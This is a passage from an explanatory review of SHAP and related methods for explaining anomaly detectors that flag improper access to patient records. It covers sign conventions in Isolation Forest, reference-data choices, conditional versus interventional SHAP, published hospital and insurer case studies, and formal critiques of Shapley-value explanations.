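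The formula gives the most weight to very small and very large combinations, which show most clearly what a single feature does. With ten features, a combination of one or nine features counts 70 times as much as a combination of five. The empty and full combinations get infinite weight, which forces the shares to add up to the right total. In the clerk's alert, the other six combinations all get equal weight, and a regression on them returns exactly 0.182, 0.132 and 0.027. When KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the combinations, its shares are estimates, and a second run can give slightly different shares for the same alert.

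LIME, an older method, also fits a simple model around one case. It creates variations on the case, runs the detector on each, and fits a linear regression that gives more weight to the variations closest to the original. A penalty keeps the regression simple. KernelSHAP uses the same kind of regression but replaces LIME's weights with the ones above and drops the penalty. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's usual settings don't recover Shapley values, so its shares may not add up to the score. *Why Are You Weird?* (2021), a paper on explaining Isolation Forests, adds that LIME's explanations are often unstable and sensitive to the developer's settings.

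TreeSHAP works only on models made of decision trees, but it doesn't need to sample combinations. For example, a tree might first split on night access, with a tenth of the training cases going down the night branch. If N is in S, TreeSHAP follows the clerk's access down that branch. If N is absent, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting the night branch by 0.1 and the other by 0.9. It tracks all the combinations together instead of starting again for each one. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) reports that this cuts the work from the order of TL2^M to TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the maximum number of leaves in a tree, M the number of features and D the maximum depth. With 20 features and trees eight splits deep, 2^M is about a million, while D² is 64.

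*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes the resulting shares as exact, but they are exact for a particular definition of "absent", and the software offers two. If the developer supplies reference data, TreeSHAP uses that. Otherwise, by default, it uses the number of training cases that went down each branch, as in the example above. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) constructs two trees that make identical predictions, yet the default method gives the same feature a positive share in one and a negative share in the other. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) attributes this problem to the method's dependence on how a model is built as well as on what it outputs. Averaging over an Isolation Forest's hundred random trees may reduce the effect, but a hospital can avoid it by supplying reference data.

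### Which number the bars add up to in an Isolation Forest

The clerk's chart is easy to read because it divides a score between 0 and 1, where higher means more unusual. Software often divides a different number, and sometimes a lower value of that number means more unusual.

Liu, Ting and Zhou's original Isolation Forest gives unusual cases high scores. The version in scikit-learn, a Python library, reverses the sign. According to its documentation, the score_samples function returns "the opposite of the anomaly score defined in the original paper". The documentation for Yobx, a tool that converts scikit-learn models to another format, gives the formula as −2^(−average path length / c), which is the original with a minus sign in front. A second scikit-learn function, decision_function, subtracts an offset (−0.5 by default) from this score so that negative numbers mean outliers.

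TreeSHAP generally explains neither of these. By default, it explains the trees' "raw" output, which varies by model according to the SHAP documentation. For an Isolation Forest, Visser and colleagues apply it to the path length. Unusual cases have short paths, so a feature that made the access look odd gets a *negative* share.

The surgical nurse's session from earlier, which took 5 splits on average, could therefore appear in any of these forms:

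| Number to explain | Nurse's value | Share of a feature that made the session more unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Original anomaly score | 0.71 | Positive |
| score_samples | −0.71 | Negative |
| decision_function, default offset | −0.21 | Negative |
| Average path length | 5 | Negative |

A reviewer who assumes that positive bars are suspicious would read three of these four charts backwards. Colour can add to the confusion, as in the path-length charts by Visser and colleagues, which show positive shares in red and negative ones in blue, so blue marks the features that made a case stand out. A reviewer can quickly check whether a chart explains path length or an anomaly score by looking at the average where it starts. In their charts it is 13.56, which can't be an anomaly score because those never exceed 1.

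Shares of the path length also don't convert directly into shares of the score. Suppose the reference sessions take 12 splits on average, and two features each shorten the nurse's path by 3.5. Shortening the path from 12 splits to 8.5 raises the score from 0.44 to 0.56, and shortening it from 8.5 to 5 raises the score from 0.56 to 0.71. The second step adds more to the score, although the two features have equal shares of the path length. A hospital that wants to divide the score itself can run KernelSHAP on the score instead, but this takes more computing time.

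Some methods use the forest's structure without calculating Shapley values. *Why Are You Weird?* describes one that follows a case through every tree and measures how much each feature shortens its path on average. For this method, the paper uses the more intuitive sign, with positive values for features that made the case anomalous. *ReForest* (2026) selects the shortest paths and turns each into a sentence, with details such as how extreme a value was in the training data. A language model then works from these sentences. One might describe a single split on volume that separated the nurse's 140 records from everyone else's 40 or fewer. The sentences are concrete, but they describe only a few of the trees, while the score averages over all of them.

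### SHAP for autoencoders

An autoencoder's score is its total reconstruction error, so the simplest approach is to run KernelSHAP on that total and get one share per feature. Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, took a less direct route in what they believed was the first use of a model-agnostic method for this purpose. They explained the features that the network had rebuilt worst:

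1. Rank the features by reconstruction error, and keep the top few that make up a chosen percentage of the total.
2. For each of these, run KernelSHAP on its *rebuilt value*, to find how the other features affected it.
3. Label a share "contributing" if it pushed the rebuilt value away from the real one, and "offsetting" if it pushed the rebuilt value towards it.
4. Display the largest shares in a table, with contributing features in red and offsetting ones in blue.

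In the earlier autoencoder example, the nurse's ward mismatch and volume accounted for 99% of the squared error, so the method would explain only those two features. If the late hour had raised the reconstructed ward mismatch towards its real value of 1, the hour would count as offsetting. A blue "offsetting" cell would mean only that the hour made the network's reconstruction of the ward mismatch slightly more accurate, but a reviewer could easily mistake it for evidence in the nurse's favour.

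Antwarg and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented prescription for a large quantity of painkillers, written for a 30-year-old man with no other illnesses. Its other features include his recent car accident. An investigator would probably see the accident as a likely reason for the prescription, but neither the reconstruction error nor its SHAP shares can establish that. The researchers also showed explanations to cost-monitoring experts at a large car manufacturer, who said the explanations helped them understand and investigate anomalies. This finding is encouraging, but the study was preliminary and in a different field.

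### What a reviewer can conclude from the chart

For the clerk's alert, a reviewer could fairly write, "The score is higher than for the reference cases partly because the access was at night." This describes the detector's output relative to a particular set of accesses. The word "partly" is there because the missing care link also contributed, and much of its effect came from its combination with the hour. The reviewer also needs to know which number the chart divides and whether higher or lower values mean a more unusual access.

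The formula contains only the detector's scores, which measure how unusual an access is, so the chart can't show that an access was improper because it happened at night. Nor does a small bar show that an access was proper. The clerk's 0.027 for volume means only that volume had little effect on the score.

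## What published systems show reviewers

Researchers have applied SHAP or LIME to several detectors of unusual access to patient records. They usually publish a ranking of features, sometimes with an example or two, and argue that this would help a reviewer. Hardly any of this work seems to have involved reviewers. The closest to a trial comes from a Belgian health insurer, whose investigators used SHAP to look into unusual billing by family doctors.

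### Reasons written by hand

Some systems give reasons without SHAP. In *Anomaly-based threat detection in smart health using machine learning*, Tabassum, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) ran Isolation Forest and local outlier factor on 1,007,727 log entries from a hospital in the north of England. The Liverpool log that Boddy and colleagues used has the same number of entries, so this is almost certainly the same data.

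The Isolation Forest marked 397 of 90,385 identifiers as anomalous. The researchers then trained other models to predict those labels, and the best one reached 99.21% accuracy. This figure measures agreement with the Isolation Forest, so it isn't evidence that either model finds snooping. It is also lower than the 99.56% that a model calling every identifier normal would have scored if the test data had the same share of anomalies.

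The paper explains its alerts with rules about how long a record stayed open. An access of 60 to 300 seconds is normal, and a longer one is an anomaly. An access under 60 seconds is also an anomaly if the patient has been discharged. In one example from March 2016, a user spent 39 seconds in the record of a patient last discharged in October 2007. A reviewer could understand this reason immediately and check it, perhaps by looking for an outpatient appointment that week.

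The rule doesn't seem to describe the detector. Tabassum and colleagues print ten sample rows from the log, and six meet the condition for a short access after discharge. But the Isolation Forest flagged fewer than one identifier in 200, so it must have been doing something other than applying that rule. SHAP has an advantage here because it calculates its shares from the detector's own output.

### Rules against Isolation Forest in simulated logs

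Hoang cites Tabassum and colleagues' results as a reason for choosing Isolation Forest, but wrongly describes their data as synthetic. Hoang's own simulated logs cover eight hospitals and clinics and come in two sets. The smaller set has about 500 sessions with 99 planted anomalies, and the larger has about 1,000 sessions with 200. The larger set also has distracting extra fields, such as department and shift type.

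The comparison is between Isolation Forest and five fixed rules, which flag any session that meets at least one of them. The results section gives these figures:

| | Rules | Isolation Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller set, recall | 0.00 | about 0.23 |
| Smaller set, precision | No correct alerts | about 0.77 |
| Larger set, recall | about 0.48 | about 0.09 |
| Larger set, precision | Not given | above 0.9 |

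The abstract contradicts the first column, giving the rules a recall of 1.00 and a precision of about 0.85 on the smaller set. The rules closely follow the definitions Hoang used to plant the anomalies, so their recall should be near 1.00. A recall of 0.00 would mean that none of the 99 anomalies triggered any of the five rules. Hoang attributes this to the rarity of accesses from outside the patient's usual provider, but the other four rules don't depend on that. Perhaps the two figures come from different versions of the experiment. The difference matters because Hoang advises organisations to start with rules to guarantee coverage, and on the larger set the rules missed about half the anomalies.

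The Isolation Forest figures are also inconsistent. On the smaller set, it caught about 23 anomalies and wrongly flagged about 7% of the 401 normal sessions, or 28, so its precision was about 0.45, not the reported 0.77. On the larger set, catching 18 anomalies with a precision above 0.9 means raising at most 20 alerts. But Hoang reports setting the threshold to the known anomaly rate, which should have produced about 200. Either the threshold description or the results must be wrong.

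Even if the larger set's figures are right, a reviewer would get good explanations of about 20 alerts and nothing about the 182 anomalies the detector missed. SHAP could explain why a missed session scored low, but only if someone thought to run it on that session.

### A ranking that matches the planted anomalies

Hoang ran SHAP on the Isolation Forest for the larger set and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP value. The right-hand column below shows the kinds of anomaly Hoang had planted.

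| Feature | Average size of share | Matching planted anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Provider mismatch | 0.6 | Access from another provider without a documented referral |
| Hour of day | 0.38 | Off-hours access by staff who normally work days |
| Accesses in the past week | 0.35 | Rapid repeated access to the same record |
| Session duration | 0.34 | Extremely long or short sessions |
| Days since discharge | 0.18 | Access long after discharge |

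All five features correspond to planted patterns. Hoang presents the ranking as support for what experts already believed, and cites Yeng and colleagues as having found similar signs of misuse. But Hoang also used their work to decide which anomalies to plant, so some of the agreement follows from how the data was made. The agreement wasn't guaranteed, because an Isolation Forest is trained without labels and could have ranked the features differently.

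The ranking is also weaker evidence about misuse than it appears. Hoang found that every feature had a correlation below 0.1 with the anomaly label, and suggests that the relationships must be non-linear. That could be true of the hour, since both very early and very late accesses might be suspicious. But provider mismatch is a yes/no feature, so its own relationship with the label can't be non-linear. If half the sessions in the larger set had a mismatch, a correlation of 0.1 would mean that about 24% of those sessions were anomalies, compared with 16% of the rest. The feature that most affected the detector's score was therefore, by itself, a poor guide to which sessions Hoang had planted, though it might still be informative in combination with others.

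It isn't clear what number these shares add up to, either. The average size for provider mismatch is 0.6, but another plot shows its shares clustering around −4 for sessions without a mismatch and rising above +4 for sessions with one. If nearly every share is about 4 in size, the average can't be 0.6. Values of 4 also can't be shares of a score between 0 and 1 in any ordinary sense. They could be shares of the path length, but then a mismatch should have a negative share, and Hoang describes it as positive.

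The colours are confusing as well. Red marks high feature values. Hoang describes accesses around midnight and in the early morning as red, but 2 a.m. is a low value on a scale from 0 to 23. A reviewer trained on these charts could easily learn to misread them.

### The nurse at 02:15

Hoang also explains individual alerts. In one, a nurse opened a patient's record at 02:15, 18 days after discharge, from a provider other than the patient's usual one. Three accesses had occurred the day before. The provider mismatch, the hour and the days since discharge all had large positive SHAP values.

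A reviewer could have read all three facts in the log entry. The chart also shows how much each one affected the score, which may help the reviewer decide what to check first. But the reviewer most needs to know whether the patient had been referred to the nurse's organisation. Hoang's list of fields for the simulated log doesn't include referrals, even though one of the five rules depends on them. Hoang recommends that organisations record referral information in the log, which would probably help a reviewer more than the chart.

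The second example is a false alarm. A doctor on call opened a record at 20:00, at the patient's usual provider, shortly after discharge. The session's length and the time since discharge raised the score, while the provider and the hour lowered it. Hoang argues that such explanations help reviewers tell suspicious accesses from benign ones. However, this access is benign because the simulation labelled it so, and a real doctor who looked up a neighbour during the same shift could get the same explanation.

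No reviewer saw either chart. Hoang leaves the design of a reviewer's screen, and studies of workload and trust, to future research.

### A checklist that asks for SHAP on every case

The same paper offers a readiness checklist for organisations that want to use this kind of monitoring. Hoang calls it a 10-item checklist, but the table contains 20 items, in four groups: governance, infrastructure, workforce and AI integration. One item requires the reviewer's software to show an overall summary of the features and a SHAP explanation for each case. Another requires at least 90% of reviewers to have a certificate from training on access logs, SHAP and bias.

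Whichever detector they use, organisations should document the outcome of at least 95% of alerts, who reviewed each one and the reason for the decision. They should also tell clinicians what triggers an alert and how to contest one.

The suggested performance target is much harder to meet. Hoang gives a precision of at least 0.6 as an example. In the earlier invented hospital, where 10 of 100,000 weekly accesses are improper, a detector that caught 8 of them could raise at most five false alerts a week and still meet that target, whereas the detector in that example raised about 1,000.

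The minimum standard for the SHAP item is that explanations are available. The suggested evidence includes screenshots, example cases and notes from usability tests, so an organisation might notice if reviewers found the charts confusing. But the organisation could still meet the standard with charts that reviewers read backwards or that don't match the detector.

### Explaining an autoencoder, and turning charts into captions

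Iqbal and colleagues applied SHAP to the reconstruction error of their variational autoencoder. They single out two features, the actions of modifying a record and downloading it. This is odd because the planted anomalies mainly involved other features. The network may have been bad at reconstructing the columns for those two actions in both normal and anomalous accesses.

They nevertheless conclude that security teams should watch closely for people modifying and downloading records in sensitive areas such as oncology and paediatrics. That might be sensible advice, but SHAP can't establish it from a synthetic log, and real nurses and doctors modify records all day.

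The model's inputs may also be unfair to employees. It has a separate yes/no column for each of the 50 user IDs, so a SHAP chart could include a bar for being user U017. An employee could reasonably object to an alert based partly on their identity. Iqbal and colleagues didn't test the explanations on reviewers, and they acknowledge that hospital administrators may need explanations that are easier to interpret and act on.

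Written captions might help non-technical reviewers understand explanation charts. *Enhancing Detection of Anomaly-Based Intrusions in Smart Health Using Explainable AI* (Abbasi, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) uses both LIME and SHAP to explain anomalies in electronic patient records. Isolation Forest performed best among its detectors. Each anomaly comes with a generated caption explaining the charts to non-technical users.

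They assess the explanations by fidelity, sparsity and stability. Fidelity requires an R² of at least 0.70, which normally means the explanation reproduces at least 70% of the variation in the output it explains. Sparsity favours explanations with few features, and stability favours those that change little when the process is repeated. They also check whether LIME and SHAP agree. These checks are sensible and a computer can calculate them all, but none measures whether a privacy officer understands the caption or closes the right alerts. Agreement between LIME and SHAP is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because both methods query the same detector and can reproduce its mistakes.

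A prototype for OpenEMR, an open-source record system, explains alerts and takes account of staff roles, which should help with jobs whose normal work looks unusual compared with other jobs. It also responds automatically, sending an email for mild anomalies and making the account read-only or suspending it for more serious ones. An administrator can reverse each action, but a nurse who loses access during a night shift may be unable to check a patient's allergies in the meantime. The administrator would see the explanation only after the system had already restricted access.

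### Belgian investigators and an unknown billing pattern

The best evidence that SHAP can help an investigator comes from billing data. In *Explainable unsupervised anomaly detection for healthcare insurance data*, De Meulemeester, De Smet and colleagues (2025) worked with the Christian Health Insurance Fund, Belgium's largest health insurer. They used about 12.9 million real billing entries from 11,851 general practitioners (GPs), including 38 whom the insurer already knew to overuse certain billing codes. The two best of their 15 detectors ranked these 38 above other GPs with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for Isolation Forest.

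They then prepared a summary for the investigators:

1. Take the highest-scoring GPs from each detector, and put those that the most detectors picked at the top of the list.
2. Calculate SHAP shares for each GP. Preparing the data had turned 66 original features into 234 columns, so add up the shares of all the columns that came from the same feature.
3. Rescale the shares and average them over the detectors, to get one chart per GP.
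4. Show the chart beside the GP's actual figures, such as their billing amounts and codes, and compare these with other GPs'.

SHAP shares can be added together, and the second step makes good use of this by showing an investigator one bar for the billing amount instead of separate bars for its mean, maximum and so on. The third step makes the list easier to read but somewhat less accurate, because an average over 15 detectors doesn't explain the score from any one of them.

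One GP near the top had large shares for medical discipline, location, type of procedure and total billing. The investigator looked up those features and found unusually high bills, mostly for orthopaedic surgery in general hospitals, including knee and hip replacements. This GP mainly assisted surgeons. Further investigation found several more GPs with the same pattern, which the insurer's experts hadn't known about.

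De Meulemeester and colleagues caution that the pattern does not in itself indicate fraud or waste. They used pseudonymised data for research only and never identified the GPs, so nobody asked these doctors to explain the pattern.

The case is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much SHAP contributed. The investigators also had the billing codes and the comparisons with other GPs, and a simple list of GPs with very high bills might have led them to the same surgeons' assistants. SHAP probably saved time by picking out a few of the 66 features to look at first, but measuring that would have required a second group of investigators working without it.

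### Why patterns are easier than people

Once the chart had pointed the Belgian investigators to orthopaedics, they could check their finding by counting the operations in the billing data, without having to trust SHAP. The GPs averaged over 1,000 entries each, so a habit of assisting in surgery was easy to confirm. A reviewer looking at the nurse's 02:15 access has only one session to examine, and the reason for it may not be in any database.

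The insurer's experts also had less to establish. The finding that some GPs mostly assist in orthopaedic surgery is complete and useful whatever their motives, but whether an access was improper depends on why the person opened the record. A misleading chart would have wasted some of the experts' time, whereas in a hospital it may lead to a disciplinary investigation of an innocent nurse.

Grouping cases also helps with random errors. KernelSHAP's sampling can make one alert's bars slightly wrong, but such errors should mostly cancel out over several hundred alerts. Systematic errors won't, so the hospital still has to check any pattern against the log.

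Hospitals could use SHAP this way on their own alerts. Suppose a hospital finds that 150 of a month's 400 alerts concern pharmacists, and that SHAP attributes a large share of the score in nearly all of those to a missing care link. Most likely, the record system doesn't link pharmacists to the patients whose prescriptions they check. The hospital can confirm this with the pharmacy manager, add the links and probably get rid of most of those alerts, without accusing anyone. If one of the 150 alerts was real snooping, though, the pattern won't identify it.

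## Why SHAP can misdescribe the detector

A hospital can check a pattern across 150 alerts against the log, but a reviewer with one alert mostly has to trust the chart. The chart can mislead even if the software calculated every share correctly, partly because the shares depend on settings it doesn't show, and partly because SHAP measures something slightly different from what a reviewer is likely to want to know.

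A very simple detector makes this easier to see. Suppose its score is:

score = 0.3 × night + 0.5 × no care link

Each feature is 1 if it applies to the access and 0 if it doesn't, and the hospital flags scores above 0.6. A nurse opens a record at night without a care link, and the access scores 0.8, which raises an alert. The same access would have scored 0.5 during the day and 0.3 at night with a care link, so the alert needed both features.

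### Different reference data, different shares

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give a short formula for the shares of a score that just adds up its features:

share = weight × (value in the alert − average value in the reference data)

The nurse's share for night therefore depends on how common night accesses are in the reference data:

| Reference data | Accesses at night | Share for night |
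|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital | 20% | 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.24 |
| Night staff | 90% | 0.3 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.03 |

If 10% of accesses in each group lack a care link, that feature's SHAP value is 0.45 in both charts. The night feature makes up about a third of the total in one chart and 6% in the other, even though both charts explain the same alert from the same detector.

Both charts are correct, because the hour is unusual for the hospital as a whole but ordinary for night staff. Comparing with night staff is arguably fairer to a nurse who always works nights. But the same access by day would not have raised an alert, so a reviewer would be wrong to read 0.03 as meaning that the hour hardly mattered.

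In *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of changing the reference data for real detectors. They explained one card transaction using only normal transactions as reference data, and then only fraudulent ones. The Isolation Forest's top features stayed mostly the same but changed order, while the autoencoder's explanation changed less. One transaction is weak evidence, and this Isolation Forest was barely better than chance at finding fraud, with an AUROC of 0.55. Psychoula and colleagues found no obvious reference point for fraud, and access auditing doesn't have one either.

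*RelShap* (2026), which proposes a variant of SHAP, argues that the choice of reference data has a negligible effect when the reference and training data have similar distributions. This should reassure a hospital choosing between two large random samples of its own log, but not one choosing between all staff and night staff, whose accesses are distributed very differently.

Another approach is to pick reference cases that resemble the anomaly, as *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) does. A hospital could compare the nurse with other nurses on the same ward and shift. The chart would then show how this access differed from the most similar ones, but anything they had in common would get no share. If this access and every reference access were at night, the share for night would be zero. Whichever comparison a hospital prefers, it can choose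 the reference data before anyone sees the alert and name them on the chart.

### Accesses that could never happen

The method described so far, called *interventional* SHAP, fills in absent features without checking whether the values form a realistic combination. Suppose a porter views a record, and one of the reference accesses is a doctor prescribing a drug. To find the expected score when only the role is known, the software keeps "porter", copies "prescribed" from the doctor, and scores a porter who prescribes drugs. The record system would never allow this, so the detector learned nothing about such cases in training.

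In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) consider hybrids that take some features from one real file and the rest from another. They prove in their first lemma that these hybrids have the same distribution as real files only if the two groups of features are independent. The groups were clearly dependent in the malware datasets they measured. Features in an access log are dependent too, because role, ward, hour and action are all connected.

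The lemma doesn't show how far the hybrids distort the shares. The distortion could be worse for an anomaly detector than for a malware classifier, because anomaly detectors are designed to give unfamiliar combinations high scores. If the prescribing porter scores 0.9, "porter" may get a long bar partly because of accesses that never happen.

Some researchers repair the hybrids before scoring them. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses only benign records as reference data and corrects each hybrid until it passes a set of validity checks. This works with KernelSHAP, but with TreeSHAP the method controls only the reference data, because it doesn't repair the hybrids inside the algorithm. A hospital could write similar rules, such as changing "prescribed" to "viewed" for porters, but they would catch only the impossible hybrids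 that somebody had thought of.

### Credit for features the detector never reads

*Conditional* SHAP avoids impossible accesses by averaging over cases that are realistic given the known features. If only "porter" is known, it averages the scores of accesses that porters really make. In the notation used earlier:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

This creates a different problem. Suppose the log has a second column, "night shift", which always matches "night" but which the detector never reads. The table shows how much night adds to the expected score, with the whole hospital as reference data:

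| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Night | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Night shift | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Interventional SHAP assigns 0.24 to the night feature and 0 to its unused copy. Under conditional SHAP, knowing either column reveals the other, so whichever is added first gets 0.24 and the other gets 0. Averaged over both orders, each gets 0.12, so the chart attributes half of night's contribution to a column the detector ignores.

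Mohseni and colleagues generalise this in three more lemmas:

- **Dilution.** If m features all reveal the same fact and the detector uses only one of them, each gets 1/m of the credit. With five versions of "night", each would get 0.048.
- **Proxy credit.** An unused feature gets a share even if it is only loosely related to a used one. Suppose 60% of agency staff's accesses are at night, against 20% for the whole hospital. If the nurse is from an agency, "agency staff" gets half of 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.2), or 0.06, although the detector has no access to that fact.
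- **Sign reversal.** The unused feature's share can change sign when the data change. If only 5% of agency staff's accesses were at night, the same formula would give −0.02.

An agency nurse who saw "agency staff" on the chart could reasonably suspect prejudice. The chart might look much the same for a detector that actually did use agency status.

Mohseni and colleagues also tested dilution by pairing 20 features of a malware detector with exact copies. The originals lost 49.5% of their credit, close to the 50% that the lemma predicts. This match may not confirm the lemma, because the lemma concerns a fixed detector, and their account of how the trees choose between duplicates suggests that they retrained the trees with the copies included. A retrained detector may use the copies, in which case it is correct for SHAP to credit them. As they increased the number of copies to 100, the loss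 stayed mostly between 40% and 50%, although it would have approached 100% if each original had kept only 1/m of its credit. With a second type of tree model, the losses were erratic, and some original features even gained credit.

The experiment does show that redundant columns can shift credit between features without affecting accuracy. In an Isolation Forest, they would also affect the detector. The forest picks features at random, so a second column for night would make splits on night nearly twice as common.

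*On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (Blum, Fang and Freytag, 2025) studies faulty sensors, a case closer to anomaly alerts. In its simulations, two sensors had related readings, and only the second was anomalous. In some cases, a test based on Shapley values misidentified the first sensor as the anomalous one, with a probability that approached one as the anomaly grew. A simpler test, which used a single term of the Shapley calculation instead of the whole average, made this error much less often. Many access-log features are related in a similar way, such as the number of records a nurse opens and the number of patients on the ward, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that the feature with the longest SHAP bar is the anomalous one.

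### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues, including SHAP co-inventor Scott Lundberg, have a good reply to much of this criticism. They argue that the two versions suit different purposes, since interventional SHAP is "true to the model" and conditional SHAP is "true to the data".

They support this with two experiments. In one, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, then reset each applicant's features to the average, starting with the one given the most credit for the prediction. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking, because the conditional ranking gave some credit to features that the model hardly used. In the other, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes. Conditional SHAP identified more of the 40, because it spread credit among related genes instead of limiting it to the few that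 the model happened to use.

A reviewer who asks why the detector raised an alert wants an explanation that is true to the model, so interventional SHAP is the better choice, even though it runs the detector on impossible accesses. Chen and colleagues recommend it for most explanations of models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend it for almost all uses, because the conditional version confuses association with causation. The matter isn't settled, though. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the interventional one can give implausibly large shares to closely related features.

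Conditional SHAP also requires averages that are hard to estimate, as *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) points out. They are probably hardest to estimate for alerts, because an alert is by design a case with few others like it.

Conditional shares may still be useful to someone auditing the whole system. The 0.06 for "agency staff" reflects the fact that agency nurses tend to get higher scores because they work nights, which a hospital ought to know. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional SHAP to find this kind of indirect bias, but note that a simple check of correlations can also find it.

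### Regrouping a feature

Somebody has to choose whether a SHAP chart represents the hour as 23:30, "evening" or "night", and that choice can change how important the hour appears. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) explained one person's result from a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000. Age was the most important feature. When they sorted ages into 12 equal ranges, replaced each age with the median of its range, and explained the same model's output again, age fell to fifth place.

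The same thing could happen with an access at 23:30. Suppose "night" runs from 22:00 to 06:00, and the explanation software groups the hours into four six-hour bands. If the median access in the last band is at 19:40, the software gives the detector 19:40 instead of 23:30. The detector no longer treats it as a night access, and the hour's share drops from 0.24 to slightly below zero.

A reviewer can catch this particular error because the chart's starting average plus its bars would total 0.5, while the score that raised the alert was 0.8. To prevent the error, the software should give the detector exactly the values it used when it raised the alert, and group them only for display.

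In a larger set of tests, Hwang and colleagues regrouped age before training, so each version had its own model. Age's rank changed by as many as 20 places for some people, and where it had ranked first, it often dropped three to five places. These results are weaker evidence about SHAP, because a model that sees only broad age ranges may really rely on age less. They matter for a hospital designing a detector, because the choice to record "hour" as a number or as "night: yes/no" will affect both the alerts and the charts.

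Unlike grouping, splitting a feature into several columns can scatter its influence. If each of 40 departments has its own yes/no column, the influence of department may be spread over 40 short bars. Hwang and colleagues add up the shares of columns that came from one feature, as the Belgian insurer's researchers did. The sum can differ slightly from the share the feature would have received as a single player. In the ward clerk's alert, the separate shares for night access and the missing care link add up to 0.313, but treating the two as one feature gives 0.310.

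### A share of zero for the feature that decides the score

Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues have a more basic objection. They argue that SHAP can be wrong about importance even with exact calculations, independent features and no impossible cases. Their smallest counterexample appears in both Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), *The Explanation Game*, and Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. It has two yes/no features, which here have access-log names for illustration:

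| Patient is a colleague | Night | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | −0.5 |
| No | Yes | 1.5 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 |

(Multiplying the outputs by 0.3 and adding 0.2 would turn them into ordinary-looking anomaly scores without affecting the argument.)

The alert is in the last row. Once the patient is a colleague, the output is 1 at any hour, so only the first feature matters to it. If all four rows are equally likely, the expected outputs are:

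| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| Colleague | 1 |
| Night | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

"Colleague" raises the expected output by 0.25 when it joins first and lowers it by 0.25 when it joins after "night", so its share is zero. "Night" adds 0.5 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its share is 0.25. A reviewer would conclude that the detector's output depended on the hour and not on who the patient was, when the reverse is true.

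*Explainability is Not a Game*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives a similar example, a model that predicts how many extra-curricular activities a student does. For one honours student, only honours status matters to the prediction. Létoffé and colleagues calculate the SHAP shares for the same model, and honours status gets zero while field of study gets −0.5. They also give examples with continuous features and smooth outputs, so the problem isn't confined to small tables.

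The exact zero depends on the assumption that all four rows are equally likely. Suppose instead that 20% of accesses in the invented access log are at night and 2% involve a colleague's record. "Colleague" then gets 0.29 and "night" gets 0.78. "Colleague" is no longer at zero, but "night", which makes no difference to this alert, still has by far the longer bar.

One reply is that the critics and SHAP measure different things. The critics call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to some smallest set of features whose values guarantee the output. SHAP measures how much knowing a feature's value changes the expected output, averaged over which other features are already known. Here, knowing only that an access was at night raises the expected output, and in that sense the share of 0.25 is correct.

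Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) anticipate this reply in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*. They answer that a feature with no bearing on a prediction should get no importance. They connect relevance to a practical test, in which someone tries to change the prediction by altering as few features as possible and never needs to alter an irrelevant one.

SHAP has the mathematical properties its defenders claim, but the critics have the better argument about how well it answers a reviewer's questions. A reviewer already knows all the features of the alert and is likely to ask whether it would still have been raised if the access had happened by day, or if the patient had been a stranger. Relevance is much closer to those questions than an average over cases where only some features are known.

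Their alternative, nuSHAP, keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value function. A set of features is worth 1 if its values guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. This suits alerts well because the output can be "flagged". In the nurse's case, neither the night-time access nor the missing care link is enough on its own to push the score past 0.6, but together they are. Each therefore gets half the credit, whatever share of the hospital's accesses happen at night. However, nuSHAP no longer shows that the missing care link adds more to the score than the night-time access does.

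Létoffé and colleagues compared the two methods' rankings on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.21 or less on six of the datasets, but it was 0.84 on one small dataset and 0.70 on another, so their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation is too strong. Low overlap means that the choice of method could change what a reviewer looks at first, but it doesn't establish which ranking is better for the reviewer.

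### What no chart of this kind can guarantee

A reviewer might also want to know whether a small change in a number would have changed the result, such as whether the surgical nurse would still have triggered an alert by opening 130 records instead of 140. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP can't in general answer such questions.

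Their theorem covers every method that is *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP. Complete is another name for efficiency, the property that makes the bars add up. Linear means that if the output is a sum of separate parts, one for each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own part. If the class of models is flexible enough, someone who sees only the shares can't be sure of doing better than random guessing about how the output responds to small changes in a feature from its present value.

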